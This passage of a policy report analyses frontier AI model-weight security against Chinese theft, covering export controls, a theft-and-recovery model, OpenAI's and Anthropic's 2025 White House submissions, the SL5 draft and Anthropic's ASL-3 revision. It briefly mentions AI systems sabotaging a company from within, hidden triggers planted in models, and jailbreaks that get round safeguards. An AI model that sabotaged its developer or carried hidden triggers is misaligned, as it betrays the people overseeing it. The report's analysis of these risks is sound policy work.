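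The reply also depends on US export policy, which Amodei doesn't control. He had wanted to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall within the export limits. The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025) attacked Trump that August for lifting his own ban on the chip. In December Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that if they remembered one point, it should be access to advanced chips. A month later the US government was moving to allow sales of the more powerful H200 as well, which Amodei called "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

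Anthropic opposed these decisions and can't be blamed for them. But they make Anthropic's own security more important, because with every chip China acquires, it could run more copies of any model it steals.

### What China would want to steal

The reply that chips matter more than weights assumes that China would steal a model to compete with the US across the whole economy and armed forces. Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, told the USCC in April 2026 that China's motives were more mixed (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

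Some of what Lohn said supports Amodei's case. In his view, China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently. American companies were racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies offered free models that were good enough for many uses and had usually been about six months behind. Beijing blocked American AI services in China. It had also discouraged purchases of American chips, and the US commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China had bought none of the chips newly offered for sale. Chinese officials might not trust a stolen model, because its developer could have hidden triggers in it. If Lohn is right, theft was probably less of a danger in 2024 and early 2025 than the critics assumed.

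But he thought the motives were growing, and in his examples a shortage of chips wouldn't protect the US much. The leading models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and a hacking unit needs fewer chips than an economy does because it runs far fewer copies of a model. Anthropic had withheld its new model Mythos from general release, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The companies had also found thousands of software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and a spy who copied a list of them could use it without any AI chips.

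Lohn also said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei thought people could hide, though it may be less than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. Either way, it is far short of the million or more chips he expected a decisive system to need.

Lohn ended by advising Congress to demand proof that AI developers can protect their technology before helping them with energy, data centres or lighter regulation. Amodei and Pottinger had welcomed much of that help without asking for this condition, though they wanted one for foreign data centres. Applying a similar condition in the United States would have served their goal better, and it would have bound Anthropic's American competitors as well.

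### Stolen methods and the need for chips

The reply is harder to defend for algorithmic insights, because a better method reduces the number of chips a country needs. A thief still needs some chips to use a stolen method, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such methods could help a country make up for worse hardware. They consider certain methods more valuable in some respects than any single model.

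They add in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A thief who studies a stolen model may therefore learn something that remains useful after the model is out of date. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before another lab finds them, while others may give one for years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example of clever methods offsetting a lack of hardware. Amodei disagreed. He praised DeepSeek's engineering, but thought that it had spent nearly as much overall as American labs and that its costs were roughly in line with the trend. Still, his essay suggests how much a stolen method could be worth. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing. Most of these improve efficiency by about 1.2 times, some by about 2 times, and occasionally one by about 10 times. A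 lab that stole a tenfold improvement could do with 100,000 chips what would otherwise take a million.

A rough calculation shows how stolen methods could shorten an American lead. Suppose an American company trains a model on a million chips, China has 50,000, and the number of chips needed falls fourfold a year, the rate Amodei estimated for cost. China could train the same model after a twentyfold fall, which would take about two years and two months, close to the longest lead Amodei thought possible. If China stole a tenfold improvement that it would otherwise have lacked, it would need only a further twofold fall, which would take six months. This probably exaggerates the effect, because such improvements are part of the yearly fall and China might have found this one itself. But it suggests that chip controls could lose much of their value if the methods leaked.

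Chip controls therefore protect the lead only if American companies also keep their best methods secret. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal secrets in casual conversation. Anthropic's policy described its security standards as protection for models, "particularly their weights". Stricter controls on the weights would do little to stop a researcher from carelessly revealing methods at a conference.

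### How often theft happens and how fast the lead recovers

Amodei is right that stolen weights become outdated, but how much this matters depends on how often China steals new ones. This report's own illustration, which uses invented numbers, assumes that thefts happen at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and that each one eliminates the US lead over China. The lead then grows by *a* months each month until it reaches *L*, the longest lead the US can hold.

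The chance of going *t* months without a theft is e^(−λt). Each month without one adds *a* to the gap, until the gap reaches its limit after *L*/*a* months. Adding up *a* × e^(−λt) over that period gives the long-run average:

average gap = (*a*/λ) × (1 − e^(−λ*L*/*a*))

If the maximum lead is 12 months, the lead recovers by half a month each month, and there is one theft a year, then *a*/λ is 6, λ*L*/*a* is 2, and the average gap is 6 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 5.2 months. The table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the share of time the US is at least six months ahead, because Amodei hoped to spend six months on safety.

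| Change | Average gap | Time at least six months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 months | 37% |
| Maximum lead of 15 months | 5.5 months | 37% |
| Chip controls that raise *a* to 0.8 | 6.8 months | 54% |
| One theft every three years | 8.8 months | 72% |

With one theft a year on average, raising the maximum lead barely raises the average lead, because the next theft usually comes before the US reaches the maximum. The gap takes two years to grow from zero to 12 months, so it is at that maximum only about 14% of the time. However high the maximum, the average can't exceed *a*/λ, which is 6 months here, so a company hoping for a longer lead loses more by leaving its weights exposed. If the maximum were Amodei's two-year lead, the average would be only 5.9 months, slightly less than he wanted to spend on safety. With one theft every three years, the same maximum would give an average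 of 13.3 months.

Chip controls do better than a higher maximum, which supports Amodei's preference for them. The table doesn't show that security beats chip controls, because cutting thefts by two-thirds is a much bigger change than raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.8. In the formula, tripling *a*, the speed of recovery, has exactly the same effect as cutting thefts to a third. With *a* at 0.5, American AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as Chinese AI. Raising *a* to 0.8 would mean slowing China by about a sixth, while tripling it would mean slowing China by 40%. It is unclear whether that is harder than preventing two-thirds of thefts. Making both changes in the table would give an average of 9.8 months.

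These results depend partly on the assumption that each theft closes the whole gap. If each closed only half of it, the average gap would be about 8.6 months instead of 5.2, almost as large as if two-thirds of the thefts had been prevented. Amodei's argument about copies is relevant because a China short of chips would gain less from each stolen model.

Another is that racing raises only the maximum lead. An American effort that made progress a fifth faster would also raise *a* to 0.8, so the formula would give the same result as it does for chip controls. The case for preferring controls would then rest on the reason Amodei gave Schneider, that they leave more time to be careful.

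Chip controls might also fail to raise *a*. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be speeding China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Or the controls might work but give Beijing more to gain from theft. If the measures that raised *a* to 0.8 also led to a theft every seven and a half months instead of every twelve, the whole gain would disappear.

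The weakest assumption in Amodei's reply is that the lead over China always recovers after a theft. If China steals important methods, or a model that can itself do AI research, its progress may speed up and the lead may grow more slowly or not at all. A capable spy agency would also try hardest when the most valuable model appeared, which Amodei expected within two or three years. If China stole that model, a large average lead over the preceding years would help little.

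## The March 2025 submissions to the White House and the reply that companies need government help

Amodei told Schneider in February 2025 that AI companies would need help from American counterintelligence to keep their best models from China. The White House had invited comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing, which gave his company, Anthropic, a chance to ask for that help. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI on 13 March. Both appealed to the rivalry with China to support different requests.

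### What each company asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the American lead in AI was "not wide and is narrowing". He thought China had four advantages. It could marshal money, energy and talent quickly, and it could press countries to adopt its AI if they wanted its infrastructure funds. He thought the other two came from the laws of democracies, because AI bills in US states would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whether or not the law allowed it.

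Anthropic (2025) repeated Amodei's forecast that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027. It grouped its requests under national security and prosperity, and included a separate section on the security of American AI companies.

| Subject | OpenAI's requests | Anthropic's requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Keep strict controls on China, but lift the caps on how much computing power friendly countries can buy | Extend the controls to Nvidia's H20, tighten the rules on small orders that smugglers could exploit, and fund more enforcement |
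| Energy and construction | Faster permits, new power lines, and priority for data centres in orders for turbines and transformers | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, with faster permits |
| Copyright | Keep training on copyrighted work legal as fair use | None |
| State law | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal scheme from state rules on "frontier model security" | None |
| Security of US AI companies | Classified threat intelligence and technical standards within the same voluntary scheme | Eight measures, including new federal standards and procurement rules |

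Anthropic's eight security requests were specific enough that anyone could check a year later whether the government had carried them out, though Anthropic named no security level or budget. Four concerned intelligence: channels for sharing information about threats, joint monitoring of adversaries, a higher priority for spying on foreign AI projects, and faster security clearances for industry staff. Anthropic also wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to write cyber and physical security standards for the data centres that train and run models, and another standard for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. The last two requests were for procurement rules that reward better security and a study of what highly autonomous models would require.

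OpenAI was most specific about security in other countries. Lehane named theft of model weights as a danger in friendly countries that host American AI, and suggested requiring data centres there to meet constantly updated rules on protecting weights and vetting staff. For American companies he proposed only the voluntary scheme, which would give them intelligence about Chinese economic espionage. His phrase "controls on model weights—if any" seems to refer to limits on exporting weights rather than protection against theft, though it sounds dismissive. Altman had put security first among his four requests the previous July, but none of OpenAI's five proposals in March was about it.

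Anthropic also wrote that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips that the US had refused to sell. Amodei's essays had left out this point, which is hard to reconcile with the reply that chips matter much more than weights. If one theft can do that much damage, a government that relies on chip controls also has to care about the laboratories' security.

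### The commercial reading

The headline of Meyer (2025), *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, presents OpenAI's argument as commercially motivated. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits and would have wanted relief from them even if China had no AI industry. It would also have wanted relief from state laws, and Lehane counted 781 proposals for those that year. Neither request is therefore much evidence of whether OpenAI believed the China-race argument.

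Lehane's copyright argument still has some force. If Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones cannot, the Americans will have worse data. But he overstated it when he wrote that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". American companies could buy licences for much of the material, which would be expensive but would not end their research.

Anthropic's requests also suited its business. It wanted cheap power, tighter controls on the chips its Chinese competitors use, and AI tools for federal employees wherever they handle text, images, audio or video. It was also facing a copyright suit, so it had a similar motive to bring up China when discussing copyright, but it did not. One company's omission in one document is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI chose to extend the argument to copyright and that the premise did not require it to.

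Lehane's argument about state law is weakest on security. He reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws benefit China. That may be true of some rules, such as those on how a chatbot treats consumers. A rule that makes American companies guard their weights also costs only American companies money, but its main effect is to keep China from getting their models, and it can do that even if Chinese companies ignore it.

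Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. He was probably thinking of its rules on safety and liability, but the bill would also have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access. His complaint that fifty states might write fifty different rules was reasonable. A single mandatory federal standard would have addressed it, but he asked for a "purely voluntary" federal scheme.

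None of this establishes bad faith. Companies use such submissions to ask for what they want, so even one that sincerely feared a Chinese lead would include its commercial wishes. It is more telling that OpenAI made few substantial security requests, which might mean it thought either that the danger was small or that Washington could do little about it.

### What SL5 would take

Defenders of both companies can reply that no company can withstand a determined state by itself, and that a company that slows down to try will lose ground to less careful rivals. The first claim is about technical limits and the second is about competition, so either could be true even if the other is false.

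RAND concluded in 2024 that implementing all the SL5 measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community". The SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4, and protection equal to what the government requires for its most closely held secrets. Everyone who comes near the hardware must be supervised. If a critical system fails, staff may have to leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, so in 2025 neither company could have offered its best model to the public and kept it at SL5.

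The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from the spring of 2026, turns this into requirements for buildings, networks and staff. It is deliberately incomplete, since its drafters began with the items that take years to prepare. They want the whole research network cut off from the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", small isolated zones for the systems that handle the weights directly. The requirements would change how researchers work:

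| Requirement | Likely cost to research |
| --- | --- |
| No outside connection to the research network | Outside data has to pass through a separate screening area, with people reviewing what the filters flag |
| Only tested and signed code inside an enclave | Researchers can't try out code interactively on systems holding the weights |
| Each enclave in a single facility, with a physical limit on outgoing data | Training one model across several sites may become impossible |
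| Shielded rooms, normally windowless, with no wireless devices, wherever staff use the network | Remote offices need expensive rebuilding and nobody can work from home |
| Two fully vetted people present at all times, and an escort for anyone else | Few people can work freely, and repairs take longer |

The limit on outgoing data shows how security and speed can conflict. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and an enclave can send out one megabyte a second. A thief would need 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. The same connection can carry well over 100,000 words a second, so people can still use the model. But companies that train a model in several places have to exchange updates between sites, and an uncompressed update can be about as large as the model itself, so each one could also take 23 days to send. The drafters suggest that staff might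 carry encrypted disks between sites once a day, an idea they call speculative.

Some safety research would also slow down. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who examine a model's internal calculations to work out what it is doing, need direct access to the weights and would have to work inside an enclave. A researcher used to trying out an idea in minutes would have to wait for someone to test and sign the code.

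The drafters try to limit the damage. People and AI models could run unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves but still within the isolated network. The drafters mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect that by then, much of a model's value will come from that research rather than from serving customers. If they are right, isolation would cost the company less in lost sales when isolation mattered most.

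Several of the draft's requirements are beyond any one company. Chipmakers must design some protections into a chip before production. The draft notes that the isolation features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Private employers also can't investigate staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft proposes a private version of the questionnaire that Americans fill in for a security clearance, but leaves open whether companies would need classified contracts or new laws to vet people adequately. It also requires companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on AI systems, but says nobody knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated opponent.

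Government help also has limits. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish notes that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government, including answers to that same clearance questionnaire. A private version of the questionnaire would create another set of records on employees' debts, relationships and foreign contacts for them to steal.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposed that the government own them. He led RAND's 2024 study, so his estimate deserves some weight. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure around the world. If so, the industry could have paid for at least a first secure site, though it would still have needed the government's knowledge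 of how states attack.

The companies could have started early despite these limits. AI Lab Watch wanted them to make SL5 possible first and adopt it later, because doing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Nevo recommended the same and argued that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress. The group behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to put all the protections in place within six months of deciding to.

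Both companies can point to this work in their defence. The group began in March 2025, the month of the submissions, and its draft lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement is evidence of planning, but it doesn't show outsiders how much either company has built.

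In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for clearances and for standards for secure buildings and encrypted computing, which match several of the gaps in the SL5 draft. OpenAI asked for threat intelligence and faster clearances for AI companies' facilities, but it wanted those clearances so that companies could work on national security projects. Neither company asked for a government-backed SL5 data centre, or for the quarterly exercises Nevo proposed, in which the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems to find their weaknesses.

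### The cost of going first

Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this was not a careful estimate. A company that spent that much while its rivals spent little would fall behind them. Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its models. If a foreign government hides a flaw in an American model to exploit in wartime, the flaw doesn't affect the company's profits until then.

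The fear of less careful rivals was realistic. Nevo read Google DeepMind's published plan as promising only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

A company that improves its security alone might also do little for the country. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and China has an independent 30% chance each year of stealing each one. China then has a 76% chance each year of getting at least one model. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, that chance falls only to 66%. If all four companies cut their own risk to 5%, it falls to 19%. The company acting alone may have spent a third of its budget to reduce the national risk by ten percentage points, and probably less, because thieves who fail there can try harder elsewhere.

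This is a strong argument against expecting one company to bear the full cost of SL5, but an equally strong one for rules that bind all companies. The argument also weakens when one company pulls ahead, since its model is then the one worth stealing. In its March submission, Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most capable AI system on the market by many measures. If that was accurate, Anthropic's security made up more than an equal share of the problem.

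Companies could afford some protections without waiting for government help. RAND's one-year list included a security plan focused on theft of the weights, tests by outsiders able to imitate the relevant attackers, and confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the other steps but which had strong industry support. Experts disagreed about some measures. For example, some thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggested letting most staff use the model through restricted interfaces, so that they could keep working without being able to copy it.

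Anthropic's history also suggests that a company can spend much more on security and stay competitive. Ladish recalled that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was two people working part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. A year later Anthropic was still selling one of the world's best models. We can't infer the cost of SL5 from this growth, because the company was not yet trying to stop state attackers, but it is evidence against the claim that any serious spending on security would have been ruinous.

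Companies could also have acted together. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops common practices for managing national security risks. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) reached the White House the day after OpenAI's submission, so the companies already had a joint channel to the government. They could have used it, or their own submissions, to propose a minimum security standard for the whole American industry, with a deadline and outside inspections. All American companies would then have shared the competitive disadvantage of tighter security. Chinese companies would not have shared it, but they would have been able to steal less.

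Neither company's submission proposed a binding rule of this kind. Anthropic came closer, because it thought the government should require companies to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It also wanted companies to disclose more about how they prevent theft. But the security standards it relied on would bind only companies that sold to the government. Amodei called for mandatory security in June 2026, fifteen months later.

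OpenAI's position is harder to defend. If competition kept it from doing more, the obvious remedy was rules that applied equally to its competitors, but it asked Washington to remove state rules on the subject without proposing a mandatory federal one. It may have feared that any binding rule would be badly written, and may have expected competitors to join the voluntary scheme.

### What Washington delivered

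In May 2025 the administration announced that it was scrapping the diffusion rule, a regulation from January that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. The rule had also limited exports of the most advanced private weights and set security conditions for some large data centres abroad. Both companies had asked for the rule to be changed rather than abolished.

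*America's AI Action Plan* followed in July. Its section "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" made one recommendation, which was for the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre to work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers, disloyal insiders and other threats. In principle, this gave Anthropic some of the cooperation it wanted, but the recommendation included no deadline, budget or minimum level of security. The section on permits for data centres and power made seven recommendations, including the use of federal land.

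The Plan did more for the government's own systems. It recommended technical standards for high-security data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies, and a researcher at IAPS, a think tank, praised this as a way to protect defence systems from rival states. Those standards could eventually help private companies, but the recommendation did not require companies to train or keep their commercial models in such data centres.

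Outside reactions were mostly favourable. A commentator at LawAI, a legal research organisation, cited Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese theft and welcomed the Plan's emphasis on the laboratories' security. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic also approved of the Plan's provisions on security coordination, and called strict export controls and transparency standards the crucial next steps. Transparency standards might reveal weak security but would not require anyone to improve it.

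In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to tell the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for its AI suppliers. This resembled Anthropic's request for procurement rules. The requirements could give companies a reason to improve their security, but only if they wanted defence business. Requirements for systems sold to the Pentagon also would not necessarily cover the newest model in a company's research network.

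By the spring of 2026 the larger gaps were still open. The draft SL5 standard left open whether companies could vet their staff well enough without new legal authority, and Lohn was urging Congress to demand proof of security before it helped developers with energy or data centres. Amodei and Altman can't be blamed for help that the government did not give. But Anthropic had asked for much of that help in writing, while OpenAI had asked for much less, so its absence excuses OpenAI less.

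## Anthropic's May 2025 security standard and the reply that protection grows with capability

Anthropic tightened its security on 22 May 2025, two months after asking the White House for help against foreign spies. That day it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's levels don't match RAND's SL1 to SL5. Anthropic published both its rules and a report on how it had carried them out, so outsiders can compare the attackers it planned for with the rival Amodei described in his essays.

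### How Anthropic decides what a model needs

The rules in force that day were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic listed dangerous abilities that a future model might have and attached a level of security to each:

| What the model can do | Security Anthropic required |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
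| Substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources | ASL-4, as Anthropic expected |
| Do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

ASL-3 security should stop most thieves other than states, and ASL-4 security should stop states as well. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It would count two years of such growth within a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold, as a dramatic speed-up.

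Anthropic treats each new model as having crossed these thresholds unless it can show that the model is well below them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how this led to ASL-3 for Opus 4. The previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the first threshold in the table. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. It did rule out a need for ASL-4. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also decided to put its next top model under stricter protection in any case, partly for practice.

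Anthropic therefore switched on ASL-3 because amateurs might use the model to build weapons. None of the reasons it gave concerned China.

### What protects the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls and described four in some detail:

- It limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause a burst of traffic that the security team could notice and block.
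- An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time.
- Staff computers run only approved programs, which keeps out the less sophisticated kinds of malicious software.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need digital signatures and sometimes extra reviews. Claude helps to check the routine ones.

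The limit on outgoing data is the most relevant to China, because it could work even after an attacker had broken in. But Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected only "over time" to reach a limit low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

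Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10% of its employees. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, down from the roughly 8% it had reported a year earlier. The company was growing fast, so the security team had probably not shrunk.

### Whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand and those it excluded from that requirement. It changed the list on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. The table compares the new list with the previous one, which took effect on 31 March.

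| Attacker | From 31 March 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who can't get into the systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who can get into those systems, or can ask to | Mostly covered | Excluded |
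| Employees whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| State hackers who specifically target Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |
| About ten other groups with the resources of a state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic had already excluded state hackers who "specifically target us" before May, and the May change concerned employees. In March it had promised to deal with "most insider risk", but in May it promised to deal only with "basic" insider risk and classed anyone with access to the systems that process weights as a "sophisticated" insider. That includes an engineer who can request an hour's access, even if he knows nothing about espionage. Anthropic did not specify whether employees of the cloud companies that run its models count as insiders, though it required those companies to have equivalent controls.

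In its public changelog, Anthropic called the May 2025 change to its security standard "a minor revision". It gave two reasons in the policy itself. First, the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and the few employees who could steal the weights hardly change that risk. A jailbreak (wording requests to get round a model's safeguards) is more likely than theft to give that many people access. Second, at the junior-researcher threshold, Anthropic worried mainly that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't usually require anyone to steal the weights.

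The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, but thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could keep out organised criminals without guarding against such employees, since criminals often hack an employee and use that employee's access.

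RAND's report supports him on that point. It argued that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so the revised ASL-3 set a somewhat lower target, even though its list of outside attackers was similar.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had broken its old rule and changed it for that reason. He admitted there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old rule but cost too much to keep. The timing does suggest that Anthropic could not, or did not want to, meet the March wording for long. But it published the change, the reason and a marked-up copy, so it wasn't hiding anything from readers who checked. Greenblatt thought that other companies' commitments were worse and that a temporary weakness in protecting Opus 4 was not a very big deal.

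Anthropic's reasoning about employees is fairly good for the danger it had in mind, though a single employee could still give the weights to everyone by putting them online, and RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly. The reasoning is much weaker for espionage, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one employee. Suppose 500 employees can request access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance every year of giving in to bribery or blackmail. The chance that at least one of them gives in is then 22% a year. With 50 such employees, it would be 2.5%. The rule that a second person must approve access would still hinder an employee acting alone, but under the revised standard Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough.

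### The excluded attackers and Amodei's rival

In his essays, Amodei names the Chinese state as the rival to stay ahead of. If China set out to steal Claude, it would be targeting Anthropic specifically, and it might recruit or coerce an employee. Anthropic excluded both threats from its ASL-3 standard, and its activation report lists "nation-state attackers" as out of scope. When Anthropic released its best model under ASL-3 in May 2025, the standard did not require it to be able to stop the Chinese state from stealing the model.

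The exclusion is better evidence than the outside ratings of SL2 or SL3, because it comes from the company's own rules. Anthropic still had some protection against China, since limits on outgoing data and two-person approval hinder any thief. It may also have had other defences that it kept secret. The exclusion doesn't show that China had stolen anything, and it doesn't contradict Amodei's statements, because he had never claimed that Anthropic could keep Chinese intelligence out in 2025. A critic can use it to argue that he wasn't taking the steps his goal required, but must first address the reason Anthropic gave for it.

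The reason was that further tests "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, since China already has nuclear weapons and expert scientists and would gain little from a model that helps amateurs. But Anthropic still didn't count losing a lead over China as a harm. A stolen model that saved Chinese companies six months of work could be harmless by Anthropic's test and still erase most of the US lead.

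### The case for adding protection as models improve

Anthropic's defenders can answer that ASL-3 served its purpose, which was to keep criminals and terrorists from getting a model that might help them build weapons. They can add that no 2025 model was going to decide a contest between the US and China, and that protection against states would come with the models that might. Anthropic calls this approach proportional and argues that it applies the strictest safeguards to the most dangerous models without holding back the rest.

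RAND similarly recommends that a company generally get one security level working well before spending heavily on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. A company that gave every model the highest protection would slow its own research to protect weights that would be out of date within a year.

Anthropic had weakened this reply in March, when it told the White House that the theft of even one leading model could significantly harm export controls. If that was true in March, it was presumably true of Opus 4 in May. Anthropic might answer that it was asking for government help because it couldn't stop such a theft alone, but that is a separate reply, and by making it Anthropic would give up the claim that the models of 2025 weren't worth protecting from China.

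A larger problem is when the stronger protection would start. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic expected to need security against states once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 31 March 2025 it split that threshold in two, requiring only ASL-3 for a model that could replace a junior researcher and reserving ASL-4 for one that dramatically sped up AI progress.

The March change got less attention than the one in May, but it matters more for the China-race argument. Anthropic could run many copies of a model that does a junior researcher's work, and so could a thief with enough chips. This is close to Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China uses a stolen AI researcher to build its successors. Greenblatt thought such a model should probably trigger ASL-4. He guessed that under the existing rules, AI research might be about five times as fast as before by the time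 Anthropic had to protect its weights from states.

Anthropic answers that the main danger from such a model is sabotage from within. That may be right for accidents and rogue behaviour, but it doesn't address the possibility that a Chinese laboratory uses the stolen model to speed up its own research.

Anthropic also kept the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic's model would then be small. It would have to say publicly how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The reasoning about extra risk applies to theft too, since China gains little from stealing a second model as good as one it already has. But this right made the promise of stronger protection for stronger models depend partly on how careful Anthropic's competitors were.

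### Whether the protection could arrive in time

To add protection as models improve, a company has to be able to build it before the important model arrives. The dates make that doubtful:

| Date | Event or forecast |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy, including a definition of ASL-3 |
| May 2024 | RAND estimates that measures against the most capable attackers could take about five years |
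| January 2025 | Amodei expects AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 |
| 2026 or 2027 | Amodei's forecast falls due |
| 2028 or 2029 | The drafters of the SL5 standard hope that companies can reach SL5 |
| Mid-2029 | RAND's five years end |

By Amodei's and RAND's dates, the decisive models would arrive one and a half to three and a half years before SL5 is achieved. Nevo made a similar judgement in 2025, writing that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from hostile states, the US would "still be years away" from being able to do it.

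ASL-3 also gives some guide to how long such work takes, since Anthropic switched the standard on 20 months after defining it in its first policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, describes ASL-3 as having proved feasible overall. But ASL-3 was protection against criminals, and Anthropic narrowed what it promised about employees just before switching the standard on. Preparing for states is far harder, and in May 2025 Anthropic had 19 months to do it before the end of 2026, or 31 before the end of 2027. Anthropic may have taken its time over ASL-3 because no model needed it yet, so the 20 months may overstate how long the work has to take.

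ASL-4 might also require less than SL5. A standard like RAND's SL4 would be quicker to reach, but it would not be enough if Beijing made a top priority of stealing the system that Amodei expected to settle the balance of power. Anthropic expected that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically might need more than ASL-4. Outsiders could not judge the company's progress toward ASL-4 security because it never published the requirements in its policy. It had promised to describe them before training or deploying a model that needed them, but it made no further change to the policy in 2025. In March it had also dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

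Meanwhile, the models were getting closer to the thresholds. In February 2026, less than nine months after switching on ASL-3, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed late security with a commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. For example, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 in place when a model needed it, it had to find an equally safe temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

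A company that kept this promise would not hand China a decisive model. But if protection against states arrived in 2029 and the model was ready in 2027, the pause could last about two years. Amodei thought two years was the longest lead the US could hope for, so waiting for security might use up all of it. By his own argument, he had a strong reason to start the slow parts of the security work early. Greenblatt's complaint also matters here, because a company that relaxes a rule shortly before it applies might do so again to avoid a two-year pause.

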